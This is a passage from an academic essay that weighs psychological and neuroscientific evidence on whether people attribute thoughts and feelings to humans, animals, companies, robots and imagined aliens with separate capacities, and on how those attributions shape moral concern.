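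People would still have to be willing to treat the machine as a participant. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes that social norms often apply differently to machines than to humans, and that adding an artificial agent to a group can upset an established pattern of cooperation. People also show less anger and gratitude towards machines, which may matter because people usually hold each other to account through these emotions. Someone who never resents a robot for breaking a promise probably no longer treats what it said as a promise. Yet *A new sociology of humans and machines* reports that people judge machines more harshly than humans for mistakes and harm. They may do so without holding machines to account, just as they can judge a blunt saw harshly for cutting badly.

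McGeer extends her account to emotions. Norms govern when it is appropriate to feel fear, resentment or gratitude and how to show it, and they vary between cultures. So when the household robot says it is afraid, its owner could answer as she would answer a child, by telling it there is nothing to fear because she will switch it on again at breakfast. If the robot keeps repeating its plea, she has learned that it doesn't respond to reasons for not being afraid. If it calms down, it is behaving as a frightened person should, and she can sensibly go on reasoning with it.

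This makes the owner a participant, but it doesn't explain why she might feel sorry for the robot. A mother who tells her child there is nothing to fear appeals to the same norm whether she says it tenderly or because she wants to get back to her book.

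## Whether attributing thought and attributing feeling are separate capacities

Robbins and Jack claim that people recognise feelings with a different capacity from the one they use to work out beliefs and goals. To show this, they need evidence beyond the thought experiment about René, from patients who seem to have lost one capacity and kept the other, from brain studies, and from surveys that ask people how much a baby, a frog or a company can think and feel.

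"Attributing feeling" can mean judging that a man is frightened, or it can mean being moved by his fear. The phenomenal stance involves both. A study might show that being moved is a separate capacity without showing whether people use the same capacity to judge that he is frightened and to judge that he wants to leave.

### Psychopathy and autism

Robbins and Jack drew on a contrast between psychopathy and autism. On their account, psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include callousness and a lack of remorse, impairs affective empathy and spares cognitive empathy, while autism does the reverse. Researchers call such a pair of findings a double dissociation. It is much better evidence for separate capacities than either finding alone, which could arise because one task demands more of a single shared capacity. For example, a man with a sprained ankle may be able to walk but not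 run because running puts more strain on the ankle. That explanation would fail if another man could run but not walk.

The evidence on psychopathy is fairly good. In experiments that Theriault and Young review, Blair and colleagues showed psychopaths images of people in distress. The psychopaths had weaker involuntary bodily reactions than normal, yet they did well on tests of working out what others think. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in children with psychopathic traits, who could follow other people's thoughts but showed less concern when asked to imagine, for example, making a friend sad by forgetting his birthday.

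Psychopaths also did well when Richell and colleagues asked them to judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Judging that a pair of eyes looks frightened means attributing a feeling, so psychopaths can apparently attribute feelings accurately while responding to them less. Robbins and Jack can say that these are rote ascriptions. A defender of Dennett can say that the psychopath learns all he needs to know about his victim's fear by taking the intentional stance, and that he lacks only a reaction to it.

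The case that autism spares affective empathy is weaker. Blair found that autistic people react to others' distress with normal bodily arousal, and Dziobek and colleagues found that they score about the same as other people on some tests of affective empathy. But Clark and colleagues found that some autistic people have difficulty identifying basic emotions in faces. Theriault and Young call the claim controversial, partly because autistic people differ so much from one another.

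Moral judgements about accidents seem to fit the original contrast. Suppose a cook serves a dish without knowing it contains nuts, and her guest falls seriously ill. Psychopaths tend to judge such accidents leniently and autistic people harshly. Theriault and Young suggest that psychopaths are unmoved by the harm, while autistic people give too little weight to the cook's innocent state of mind.

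More recent work makes it harder to say that autism impairs cognitive empathy as a whole. In *Deconstructing Theory-of-Mind Impairment in High-Functioning Adults with Autism*, Rosenthal, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019) used a new task and mathematical models of people's choices to separate several parts of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. The autistic adults had trouble learning other people's intentions, but they tracked beliefs and reasoned about minds without difficulty.

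In a review published the same year, Gernsbacher and Yergeau raised the more basic problem that results from tests of mind-reading often fail to replicate, and that different tests of what should be the same ability give inconsistent results. Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016) had people with and without autism interpret the mental states of others with and without autism. They concluded that autistic people's problems in communicating may partly reflect a failure by non-autistic people to understand them, which supports McGeer's view that each group has difficulty understanding the other.

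Robbins and Jack could drop autism from their double dissociation and look to other conditions for patients with poor cognitive empathy and intact affective empathy. Theriault and Young mention studies that report this pattern in bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder and frontotemporal lobar degeneration, a disease that destroys parts of the front and sides of the brain. Such patients would restore the double dissociation, though it would still be between understanding people and responding to them emotionally.

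### What the brain evidence separates

Brain injuries give more direct evidence, because they can disrupt one ability in someone who previously had both. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues found that damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, towards the side of the frontal lobe, particularly impairs affective empathy. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, lower down and nearer the middle, goes with poor cognitive empathy. This double dissociation doesn't depend on evidence from autism.

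The case of another patient, SM, suggests instead that the two capacities may share a basis. Her amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, was damaged on both sides. When Heberlein and Adolphs showed her Heider and Simmel's film of moving shapes, she mostly described how the shapes moved, and she used far fewer emotional and social words than healthy viewers did. Attributing thoughts and attributing feelings may both depend on first seeing the shapes as agents. SM is only one patient, but her case gives researchers reason to look for shared abilities as well as separate ones.

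Studies of pain seem to reveal a mechanism specific to feeling. In one common design, a coloured light shows a volunteer in a scanner whether she or her partner is about to get a painful electric shock. She can't see, hear or touch her partner. In a meta-analysis of such experiments, Lamm and colleagues found that parts of the cingulate cortex and the anterior insula became active in both cases. The same regions responded when volunteers saw pictures of painful events, such as a car door slamming on someone's fingers.

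Theriault and Young base their suggestion about reused pain circuits on these results. But an experiment that compares a volunteer's own pain with her partner's doesn't compare attributing pain with attributing belief. It also doesn't show that the volunteer needs this activity to judge that her partner is in pain, since she already knows this from the light.

Jack's opposing-domains hypothesis is more ambitious, because it assigns a pattern of brain activity to each stance. Friedman and Jack describe two large brain networks, and activity in one tends to suppress the other. The default mode network becomes active when people try to understand their own or others' emotions and mental states. The task-positive network becomes active during non-social tasks that need sustained attention, such as mathematics, logic and mechanical reasoning. Researchers have observed this opposition in people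 resting in a scanner and even in anaesthetised animals, so it can't be merely a product of experimenters' tasks.

On this hypothesis, a person takes the phenomenal stance when activity in the default network rises and activity in the task-positive network falls. The physical stance shows the opposite pattern. The intentional stance raises activity in both networks at once, as creative thinking does. This would explain the tension that Jack and colleagues noticed between examining a mechanism and feeling sorry for it.

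The imaging that Friedman and Jack cite supports a division between thinking about minds and thinking about mechanisms. It is much weaker evidence for a division between attributing thought and attributing feeling, because understanding emotions and understanding other mental states both engage the default network. On their account, attributing beliefs differs from attributing feelings only in what the task-positive network is doing at the same time.

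Friedman and Jack also define the intentional stance more narrowly than Dennett did. They identify it with "emotionally disengaged and instrumental forms of self-serving social cognition". That description would suit someone planning to outwit a business rival, but a teacher trying to work out what her pupil believes about fractions is also taking Dennett's intentional stance, and she may be warmly engaged and have nothing to gain. If her brain showed the pattern of activity that Friedman and Jack associate with the phenomenal stance, their two patterns would distinguish warm from cold ways of thinking about people rather than attributing feelings from attributing beliefs.

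### Agency and Experience

Psychologists have also approached the question by asking people to compare the mental capacities of different characters. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people through a website. The surveys covered 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a family dog, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God and the sociable robot Kismet. In each survey, a respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters on one question, such as whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was more capable of feeling pain. The questions covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more.

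Gray and colleagues averaged the answers to score each character on each capacity. They then looked for capacities whose scores rose and fell together across the characters. If characters that scored high on hunger also scored high on fear, for instance, a single dimension could account for both. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few dimensions that best reproduce the whole pattern of scores.

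Two dimensions accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the scores. One dimension, Experience, covered 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy. The other, Agency, covered seven, including self-control, morality, memory and planning. Respondents saw God as having a great deal of Agency but little Experience. Theriault and Young treat Agency as roughly equivalent to the intentional stance and Experience as roughly equivalent to the phenomenal stance.

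Gray and colleagues report that Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variance and Agency for 8 per cent, but these figures describe the dimensions before they were rotated. The analysis first finds the line along which the characters differ most, which accounts for the 88 per cent, and then a second line at right angles to it. The researchers rotate these lines so that each capacity falls as close as possible to one of them. Rotation leaves the characters where they are but divides the variance differently between the lines. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) lists how strongly each capacity goes with each dimension after rotation. By those figures, Experience and Agency each account for about 48 per cent.

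The 88 per cent therefore largely reflects differences in how much mind people thought the characters had. A dead woman scored low on almost everything and an adult scored high. It doesn't show that feeling matters eleven times as much as thought when people judge minds. The distinction between Agency and Experience depends on the smaller remaining variation, to which unusual characters such as God and the robot probably contributed a good deal.

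The same list gives a reason not to equate Experience with phenomenal consciousness. In the survey on consciousness, people judged which character was more capable of "having experiences and being aware of things". Their answers matched Experience at 0.71 and Agency at 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. Pride had the same two figures, and thought matched Agency at 0.73 and Experience at 0.68. Hunger clearly belongs with Experience and self-control with Agency, but consciousness and thought are split almost evenly between the two.

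Even two sharply distinct dimensions wouldn't have to come from two capacities. If people rated a box of balls, their ratings would vary along separate dimensions of colour and size, although people judge both by eye. If the box contained peaches, softer ones would tend to be sweeter, so softness and sweetness might form one dimension even though people judge them by touch and taste. The surveys measure which abilities people think which beings have, but not how people arrive at those opinions.

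### One dimension, three or five

Other researchers have found different numbers of dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argued that Gray and colleagues had measured how people compare *beings*, since each survey covered only one capacity. To learn which capacities people think go together, they asked each participant to rate a single being on 40 capacities. In their first study, 200 people judged a beetle and 205 judged a robot, chosen because people disagree about what each can do. If those who thought a beetle could feel pain also tended to think it could feel fear, they presumably saw pain and fear as related.

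Weisman and colleagues found three groups of capacities, which they called body, heart and mind. Body included hunger, pain and fear, heart included guilt, pride and telling right from wrong, and mind included seeing, remembering and working towards a goal. A second study with 406 people gave the same result, as did a third in which each person judged both the beetle and the robot. In a fourth, 431 people each judged one of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human. Weisman and colleagues also repeated the original study by Gray and colleagues with 248 people and again found Agency and Experience. They think the results may differ because people use one scheme to compare beings and another to sort mental abilities.

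The three groups of capacities are awkward for anyone who wants to derive two stances from two dimensions. Pain and guilt are both feelings, but they fell into different groups, and guilt was grouped with self-restraint. The capacity to have intentions, which should be the best example of what the intentional stance attributes, belonged about equally to all three groups.

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions. In one of his studies, 415 people judged an adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home-care robot on 54 capacities. His Affect dimension resembles Experience, but Agency split into one dimension covering moral judgement, planning and understanding others, and another covering perceiving, learning, communicating and acting. He also asked some people which capacities they would *want* a robot to have. In the largest sample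 that answered this question, 159 people, five dimensions fitted best, with pleasant and unpleasant feelings separated. But people can want a robot to be cheerful without wanting it to suffer, so this separation hardly shows that they recognise cheerfulness and suffering by different means.

At the other extreme, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, found only one dimension, running from no mind to a highly developed mind. Across four studies, 270 students rated at least 40 entities each, including a chair, a virus, a mouse, Google and a murderer. The dimension accounted for 80 to 85 per cent of the variance, close to the 88 per cent in the original study. Tzelios and colleagues asked about only 11 capacities, which made finer distinctions harder to detect. They also included rocks and chairs, which score low on every capacity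 and so make a single dimension more likely to dominate.

The dimensions people use to attribute minds also vary by culture. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, found Agency and Experience among 186 American adults and 202 Canadian students. Their Fijian samples, 77 indigenous Fijians and 214 Fijians of Indian descent, had a third dimension for social relationships. The more plausible explanation is that people everywhere can think about relationships, but some communities treat them as a more distinct part of having a mind. If each dimension instead marked a built-in capacity, Fijians would have one that North Americans lack.

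### Differences between raters

The ratings are better used to test whether people who differ in personality also differ in the minds they see. Kurt Gray, Jenkins, Heberlein and Wegner tested this in a study whose abstract appears in MindBlog's *Distortions of mind perception in psychopathology* (2011). Participants rated various entities and filled in questionnaires about autistic traits, psychopathic traits and schizotypy, a set of traits related to schizophrenia. Those with more autistic traits saw less Agency in adult humans. Those with more psychopathic traits saw less Experience in adults, children and animals. Those high in schizotypy saw more of both in things that most people think have no mind. *Differential patterns in mind perception in subclinical paranoia* (2021) gives trees and the dead as examples of such things.

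Tharp, Holtzman and Eadeh (2017), in *Mind Perception and Individual Differences*, obtained consistent results with 180 participants. They also found that the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits, predicted the ratings almost as well as the three clinical scales. The ratings may therefore reflect ordinary differences in personality as much as a failure of some specialised capacity.

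The result for autistic traits is also too narrow to suggest a damaged capacity for attributing Agency. According to *Relationship between autism and mind perception of selves, others, and toy objects*, earlier work found no meaningful link between autism and the minds that people attribute to children, animals or supernatural beings. Someone with a general difficulty attributing plans and intentions should also attribute fewer of them to God. People with autistic traits may instead find other adults erratic, and so rate them low on planning and self-control. *Mind perception and moral judgment in autism* compared autistic participants with others and found that both groups distinguished Agency from Experience in much the same way.

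The result for psychopathic traits is more helpful to Robbins and Jack. Psychopaths can tell what someone is feeling from a photograph of the person's eyes, yet people with more psychopathic traits credit others with less capacity to feel. Perhaps people who are never moved by others' feelings come to think that there is less feeling in the world. In that case, affective empathy would influence what people attribute as well as how they react. But callous people also have a motive to tell themselves that their victims don't feel much, and the correlation can't show whether the callousness or the belief came first.

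### Companies that believe but don't get depressed

Companies are a natural test because people often talk about their plans but rarely pity them. Knobe and Prinz (2008) asked people about sentences that attribute mental states to groups. Theriault and Young report that people found it natural to say that ACME Corporation *believes* it can increase its revenue by opening 20 new stores, but were reluctant to say that it *feels depressed* about the expansion's failure to make money. Later work by Arico and colleagues suggested that people mean it literally when they say a company believes something.

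Knobe and Prinz proposed that people attribute beliefs and intentions widely because this helps them predict behaviour, but that attributing feelings is more closely tied to moral concern and may depend on further cues. One such cue might be a body that people can empathise with. If so, people would use different cues for thought and feeling, as the separate-stance view predicts.

Sytsma and Machery objected that the comparison was unfair. A depressed person cries, loses sleep and snaps at her family, and a company can do none of these things. People may refuse to call ACME depressed because nothing it does would count as evidence of depression, just as they would refuse to say it believes it has left the oven on. Dennett's account already allows for this, since he attributes only states that help predict what a system will do. A fairer test would use a feeling whose effects a company can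 display. ACME might sue a former partner at ruinous cost, refuse every settlement and reject a profitable deal just because he recommended it. If people said ACME wanted revenge but denied that it felt any anger, the difference would be harder to explain by a lack of relevant behaviour.

Huebner and colleagues asked students in Hong Kong similar questions and found them more willing than American students to attribute feelings to groups. The reluctance that Knobe and Prinz observed may partly reflect Western individualism. The result makes it unlikely that people are simply unable to attribute feeling to something without a single body. It doesn't rule out two separate capacities, since a culture could teach people where to apply each.

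### From two capacities to two stances

Even if attributing thought and attributing feeling are separate capacities, people might still use both in a single strategy. A driver pulling out of a side road looks and listens for traffic. Sight and hearing are separate capacities, since an injury can take away one and leave the other, but she uses both to judge whether a car is coming. In the same way, a woman may reason that her elderly father wants to stay in his own house, feel a pang as she imagines his shame at needing help, and use both to predict that he will hide his next fall from her.

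One capacity could also serve two stances. A critic who can imagine how a bad review will hurt may use that ability to soften her verdict or to wound a rival as deeply as possible. Finding that people understand thoughts and feelings with the same brain network would therefore not refute the separate-stance view, if that view concerns what people do with their understanding.

Treating every dissociation as evidence for a separate stance would also produce too many stances. If psychopathy justifies a phenomenal stance, then by the same reasoning Rosenthal and colleagues' result would justify one stance for beliefs and another for intentions. But taking the intentional stance involves attributing both together, and nobody has proposed dividing it.

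If a new stance has to be a new strategy for prediction, the clinical evidence gives little support for one. Psychopaths seem to understand other people well enough without strong affective responses. Robbins and Jack would need patients who made characteristic mistakes because they had lost those responses, such as failing to foresee that a humiliated colleague would resign from a job he needed. They would also have to show that the mistakes continued even after the patients were told how humiliated people tend to behave. Otherwise, general knowledge about people would be enough to correct the predictions, and the design stance already allows for such knowledge.

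One experiment suggests that people may attribute feelings to a robot as part of trying to predict what it will do. Waytz and colleagues showed people videos of robots and stopped each video partway through an action, for example after a robot had cleared some dishes from a table but before it put them in a drawer or on the counter. Some participants earned bonuses for predicting correctly, while others only watched. Those who had to predict anthropomorphised the robots more, on questions that covered consciousness and emotions as well as intentions and desires. Theriault and Young report only the overall difference, so the difference may have been smaller for emotions than for the other mental states. Still, the result is consistent with people using a single strategy, in which they attribute whatever mental states seem to help them predict.

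The strongest evidence is for a separate psychological capacity to *respond* to feelings. Psychopathy and the brain injuries both suggest that people can understand others without being moved in the normal way. There is much less evidence that people *recognise* feelings with one capacity and thoughts with another. The default network is active for both, and the rating studies don't agree on whether feelings belong together. Robbins and Jack can accept this if the felt response defines their stance, but it is harder for Theriault and Young to accept, because they define theirs as attributing emotional experience, which psychopaths seem able to do.

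Psychopathy also shows that someone can recognise another person's fear without feeling the moral concern that normally goes with it. Robbins and Jack will say that the psychopath fails to take the phenomenal stance, while Dennett could say that the psychopath never adopts the personal stance. To decide between these explanations, it would help to find a doctor who feels nothing when her patients suffer but still gets up at three in the morning to treat them because she thinks she owes it to them. If she had kept her moral commitment after losing all affective empathy, the commitment could not depend on still having that empathy.

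## Which attributed states make people care

On the separate-stance view, people care about a being because they see it as a subject of experience. If so, telling people that a creature can suffer should make them much more reluctant to harm it, and telling them that it can reason should make less difference. Researchers have tested this with monkeys, androids and imaginary aliens. The capacity to suffer usually matters most, but people sometimes protect a being for other reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether the people in these studies were attributing phenomenal consciousness.

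### Concern and attributed experience

Gray, Gray and Wegner found the dimensions of Agency and Experience in an online survey, in which they also asked respondents which of two characters they would find it more painful to harm. The answers correlated strongly with Experience (0.85) and only weakly with Agency (0.26). Theriault and Young point out that Agency was instead associated with judgements about punishing a character for causing harm. But a correlation doesn't show whether attributing Experience makes people reluctant to harm a character or the reluctance comes first. Someone who would hate to hurt a baby may credit it with a rich inner life for that reason.

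*The Phenomenal Stance Revisited* reports four studies by Jack and Robbins on how mind attribution and moral concern affect each other. In two of them, they varied the description of a creature's mental capacities and measured people's moral concern for it. Concern depended mainly on attributed experience, such as awareness and feelings, rather than on attributed agency, such as thoughts and free will. In the other two, they varied people's moral concern and measured how much mind people attributed. Greater concern led people to attribute more mind, with a stronger effect for experience than for agency.

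The separate-stance view predicts the effect of the descriptions, but the effect also raises a question about the role Robbins and Jack give to feeling. They would call it a rote ascription when a person merely accepts a written statement that a creature has feelings. If such statements are enough to raise concern, people may not need a felt appreciation of what the creature goes through in order to care about it. Alternatively, the descriptions may have been vivid enough to produce that appreciation, which then caused the concern.

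The effect of concern on attribution fits Robbins and Jack's idea that recognising suffering and caring about it belong together. It fits less well with Dennett's view that an observer first sees an agent and then decides whether to make a moral commitment to it. Suppose a farmer gives his daughter one of the lambs to look after. Within a week she may be sure that it gets lonely at night, though she has never thought this of the rest of the flock. Dennett could reply that her commitment has biased her judgement. The bias would be stronger for attributions of experience, because thinking that the lamb gets lonely justifies her visits to the barn in a way that thinking it makes plans does not.

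Phelan and Waytz (2012) report in *The Moral Cognition/Consciousness Connection* that Jack and Robbins also found evidence of a subtle tension between seeing something as a physical entity and seeing it as a subject of experience. The printer example was meant to illustrate this tension.

Most of the research on this question has used Western participants. Jaeger and Bosten (2026), in *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing Across Six Diverse Cultures*, surveyed 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, moral standing, or how far a being counts as a moral patient, was most strongly related to perceived sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. The link is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Western cultures. Like the earlier correlations, however, this one does not establish whether perceiving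 sentience leads people to grant moral standing or the reverse.

### Monkeys and aliens

Philosophers have long disagreed about what gives a being moral standing. Utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer appeal to its capacity to suffer, whereas Immanuel Kant appealed to its rationality. In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) think that each tradition has built on one of two cues that ordinary people use. They call these cues Experience, the capacity for pleasure and pain, and Agency, complexity of thought and way of life. If both cues count independently, people should sometimes object to harming a being because of its Agency alone.

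Theriault and Young describe studies in which Sytsma and Machery asked people about lethal experiments on monkeys. People's objections depended on the monkeys' Experience and not on their Agency, as Robbins and Jack would expect. When Sytsma and Machery asked whether humans could experiment on a newly discovered race of aliens, people objected more if the aliens had Agency, and Experience made no difference. When the question was about a single alien, Agency mattered again and Experience had a small effect.

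Theriault and Young suggest that Experience matters more when people think about individuals than when they think about groups. That would explain the difference between the single alien and the alien race, but not why the monkeys' Agency had no effect. People already know that monkeys don't write laws or build cities, so a description of a clever monkey probably does little to change how they see monkeys. They have no such knowledge of aliens, so they have to rely on what the researchers tell them.

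The result for the alien race challenges the view that concern depends only on attributed experience. It also bears on Theriault and Young's toaster argument, which left open whether we dismiss the chess computer because it lacks feelings or because it lacks plans of its own. The aliens with Agency had a complex way of life, and people objected to killing them whether or not they could feel much. A defender of Dennett can say that these people cared because of states that the intentional stance attributes.

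Robbins and Jack can reasonably answer that a reader who learns that a race has a complicated society may find it hard to believe that its members feel nothing, even when told so. She may imagine funerals and quarrels over inheritances, and object to the experiments because of the grief they would cause. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask participants what they thought the aliens felt, and check that the effect of Agency remained among those who believed the aliens felt nothing.

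Sytsma and Machery also cite the debate at Valladolid in 1550–51, where Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda and Bartolomé de las Casas argued over whether Spain could rightfully enslave the indigenous people of the Americas. Sepúlveda called them uncivilised. Las Casas replied that they had sophisticated languages and societies and lived under their own laws. Neither man rested his case on whether indigenous people could suffer. Theriault and Young add that Las Casas succeeded and that a papal decree followed, but the decree they quote was issued by Paul III in 1537, before the debate. The example is also weaker than it looks, because both men presumably knew that indigenous people felt pain and so had no reason to argue about it. That they argued about the capacity in dispute doesn't tell us which capacity mattered more to them.

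Theriault and Young use a scene from Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* to show how the two cues can conflict. A talking cow comes to the table, says that she wants to be eaten and recommends parts of her body. Arthur Dent, a human traveller, is disgusted and asks for a green salad. If only the wishes of rational beings mattered to Arthur, he would order the steak. Theriault and Young conclude that the cow's capacity to feel still matters to him. But he may also distrust her wish because breeders bred it into her, just as the household robot's owner might distrust a plea that a manufacturer had recorded.

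Some moral judgements don't seem to depend on any attributed mental states. In six studies with 2,217 participants, *Humans first* (Caviola and colleagues, 2022) found that most participants prioritised humans over animals even when the animals had equal or greater mental capacities. *Cruel nature* (2014) argues that researchers have overlooked how much people's judgements of an animal's standing depend on whether it is harmful. A gardener who believes that wasps and bees feel equally little may still rescue only the bee from a glass of lemonade. Phelan and Waytz mention pollution, which seems wrong mainly because it damages an environment that feels nothing. The separate-stance view can allow for all this if it claims only that attributed experience is one important source of concern.

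### Whether people have the concept

Philosophers count pain, joy, seeing red and smelling coffee as phenomenally conscious, and they often assume that everyone sorts mental states this way. If ordinary people do not, saying that they attribute phenomenal consciousness is misleading, and Robbins and Jack need a different description of what people attribute when they take the phenomenal stance.

Early evidence that people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness came from Knobe and Prinz (2008). *Intuitions about consciousness* asked people to rate sentences about Acme Corporation from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored 2.8. A sentence saying that Acme was upset about a court's ruling scored 5.3, while one saying that it was feeling upset scored 1.9. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people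 will credit a company with regret but not with *feeling* it, because they think the company lacks phenomenal consciousness. Knobe and Prinz attributed this to the company's physical make-up, since it is composed of other agents. People were much more willing to say that an enchanted chair could feel happy or sad (5.6) than that Acme could (1.8), although a chair looks nothing like a human being.

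These sentences differ in more than the word "feeling". In the versions people accepted, Acme regrets its decision or is upset about a ruling. The versions they rejected don't say what the regret or upset is about, and people may have found it odd for a company to be upset about nothing in particular.

Sytsma and Machery, in *How to Study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, set a stricter standard, under which researchers must show that people attribute phenomenal states to some agents and not others, and that this doesn't merely reflect differences in how the agents behave or function. Comparing people with companies fails the second requirement, because companies also behave differently. When 22 students rated sentences about behaviour, "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" scored 6.2, while "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2. This gap was about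 as large as the one between sentences about the company's beliefs and sentences about its feelings, so people could have rejected the sentences about feelings without having any concept of phenomenal consciousness. The enchanted chair doesn't help Knobe and Prinz either, since readers presumably imagine that it can also behave as if it had feelings, for example by sulking.

In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2010), Sytsma and Machery compared different states of the same agent. They described a simple robot that could pick out a red box and that pulled away when a box gave it an electric shock. Philosophers denied that the robot saw red or felt pain. People without philosophical training also denied that it felt pain, but tended to say that it saw red. Philosophers consider seeing red a textbook example of a phenomenally conscious state, so by their account anyone who thinks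 a robot has no experience should deny both. Sytsma and Machery proposed that ordinary people connect experience with valence, which means how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and that pain has much more of it than seeing a red box.

An obvious objection is that "see" has two meanings. A supermarket door sees a customer in the sense that it detects her, and the participants may have meant only this. Sytsma answered that if people had found the question ambiguous, their answers should have formed two clusters, and they did not. Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan have since defended the philosophers' conception of experience against this work. In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma acknowledges that later findings by critics may threaten his and Machery's claim that ordinary people lack the concept, and he reports four new studies in response.

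Bryce Huebner also tested how much an agent's physical make-up matters. He described a character named David as an ordinary human, a human body with a computer for a brain, a robot with a human brain, or a robot controlled by a computer. Each of 95 participants read one version and said whether David believed that 2+2=4 and whether he would feel pain. Most participants attributed the belief to him, whichever version they read. Pain ratings were higher for the ordinary human than for each of the other versions. Of the 25 people who read about the human body with a computer for a brain, 11 agreed that David would feel pain, eight disagreed and six did neither.

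A second experiment, with 109 participants, replaced pain with happiness. The ordinary human again scored higher than both versions with a computer inside, but not reliably higher than the robot with a human brain. People therefore seem willing to attribute beliefs to almost any suitably organised thing, but are divided over whether feelings require a brain or a human body. This partly supports Knobe and Prinz. Sytsma likewise found that when people explained why a robot couldn't feel pain, they tended to mention that it was metal or mechanical.

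Huebner's figures need some caution, though. Neither experiment found a significant difference when the effect of David's body on belief was compared directly with its effect on feeling. The body significantly affected ratings of pain and happiness but not belief, which is weaker evidence of a difference than it sounds. With groups this small, two effects of similar size could still differ in whether they reach statistical significance.

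Huebner thought that debates about phenomenal consciousness had distracted philosophers from what pain and emotion have in common, and that this common element strongly influences how people distinguish mere things from beings that matter morally. He and Jesse Prinz had 89 people read about a scientist who switched off an android and erased its program without asking permission. The android was described as able either to feel pain or to have emotions such as hope and fear. Participants rated the scientist's action from 1 (completely permissible) to 7 (morally forbidden). The average ratings barely differed, at 3.10 for the android with pain and 3.21 for the one with emotions.

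Both averages fall on the permissive side of the scale. Either people think a feeling android has only a weak claim on us, or they didn't believe the description. The second is quite likely, given how reluctant people are to credit robots with pain. Since the experiment had no android without feelings, it can't show how much difference either capacity made.

Robbins and Jack's view could hold even if ordinary people have no concept of phenomenal consciousness. A toddler can fear predators without knowing what lions and crocodiles have in common. In the same way, people could respond specially to phenomenally conscious states without classifying them together. But this requires them to respond specially to the whole class, and people don't feel protective of a robot because it can see red. The states that seem to matter to them are the pleasant or unpleasant ones.

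### The affective stance

Wyrwa (2025), in *The bad and the good about the phenomenal stance*, agrees with Robbins and Jack that everyday psychology does more than explain and predict behaviour, and that attributing mental states affects whom we treat as moral patients. He rejects their account of which states do this, partly because of the doubts about a folk concept and partly because they often treat phenomenal and emotional states as the same. Some conscious states, such as seeing that a wall is grey, involve no emotion, and some emotions are arguably not conscious, as when a man slams every kitchen cupboard and sincerely says that he isn't angry.

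In his own experiments, attributing conscious states affected how people perceived moral agents, the ones who act, as well as moral patients. Attributing some of these states lowered perceived moral patiency. This contradicts a simple form of the separate-stance view, on which the more phenomenal states we attribute to someone, the more we care about her well-being.

In research on blame, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner have argued that people tend to cast others either as agents who do things or as patients who suffer them. A conscious state that makes someone seem alert and in control might therefore make them seem less vulnerable. For example, a burglar who is fully aware of what he is doing gets less sympathy than one who is sleepwalking.

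Wyrwa proposes that whether people see something as a moral patient depends instead on whether they attribute affective states to it, meaning affects, emotions and moods. He calls this the affective stance. It accounts for the earlier findings that people care about pain and fear, which are unpleasant, but are unmoved by a robot's ability to see red. It would also explain why the android with pain and the android with hopes and fears received the same ratings.

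Mazor, Risoli and colleagues report results in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments* that seem to count against him. In three experiments, they told 652 adults about pairs of alien species that differed in what they could do. A fire had trapped a group of each species, and the participant could save only one. The more capable group always had ten aliens. If a participant saved that group, the less capable group had one more alien for the next participant, and otherwise it had one fewer. The size of the less capable group therefore drifted towards the point at which people thought the two groups equally worth saving.

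In the first experiment, people valued ten aliens with finer visual awareness, such as the ability to distinguish very similar shades of red, about as highly as 14 without it. They valued ten aliens with a richer emotional life only as highly as 12 without one. In the second experiment, which had 212 participants, people valued ten aliens who could tell similar objects apart about as highly as 16 who could not. For aliens who could recognise themselves in a mirror, the equivalent number was between 12 and 13, although this ability did most to convince people that the aliens were conscious. The third experiment, with 390 participants, produced much the same pattern.

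Good eyesight should hardly matter if concern depends on attributed affect, so its influence counts against that view, but less than it first appears to. In the pair that differed in emotional life, both species had good and bad moods, enjoyed sweet berries and disliked the cold. The more capable species only showed subtler signs of affect, such as enduring more cold to reach a sweeter berry. The experiment therefore compared more affect with less, and didn't test how people would treat aliens with none. The chains were also only ten people long, so the numbers had probably not settled.

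Participants may also have judged an alien that distinguishes fine shades and learns quickly to be clever, and Sytsma and Machery found that people care about aliens' Agency. Or participants may have assumed that a species that sees more also feels more. Mazor and colleagues asked how conscious each species was, but not how much it could suffer.

Hiding after stealing food is another behaviour that made aliens seem more conscious without making people keener to save them. In the second experiment, people valued aliens who hid slightly less than aliens who didn't. Both species sometimes stole, but the one that hid may have struck people as sly, which would fit the finding that people grant less moral standing to harmful animals.

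### Emotions about something

Wyrwa offers the affective stance as an addition to Dennett's framework, but his argument might support the view that the intentional stance is enough. Emotions are usually about something, as when a dog fears the vet or a widower grieves for his wife. If people care about a creature because they think it is afraid of something or longs for something, then the intentional stance already covers the states they attribute to it, and they don't need a special stance to detect what its experience feels like.

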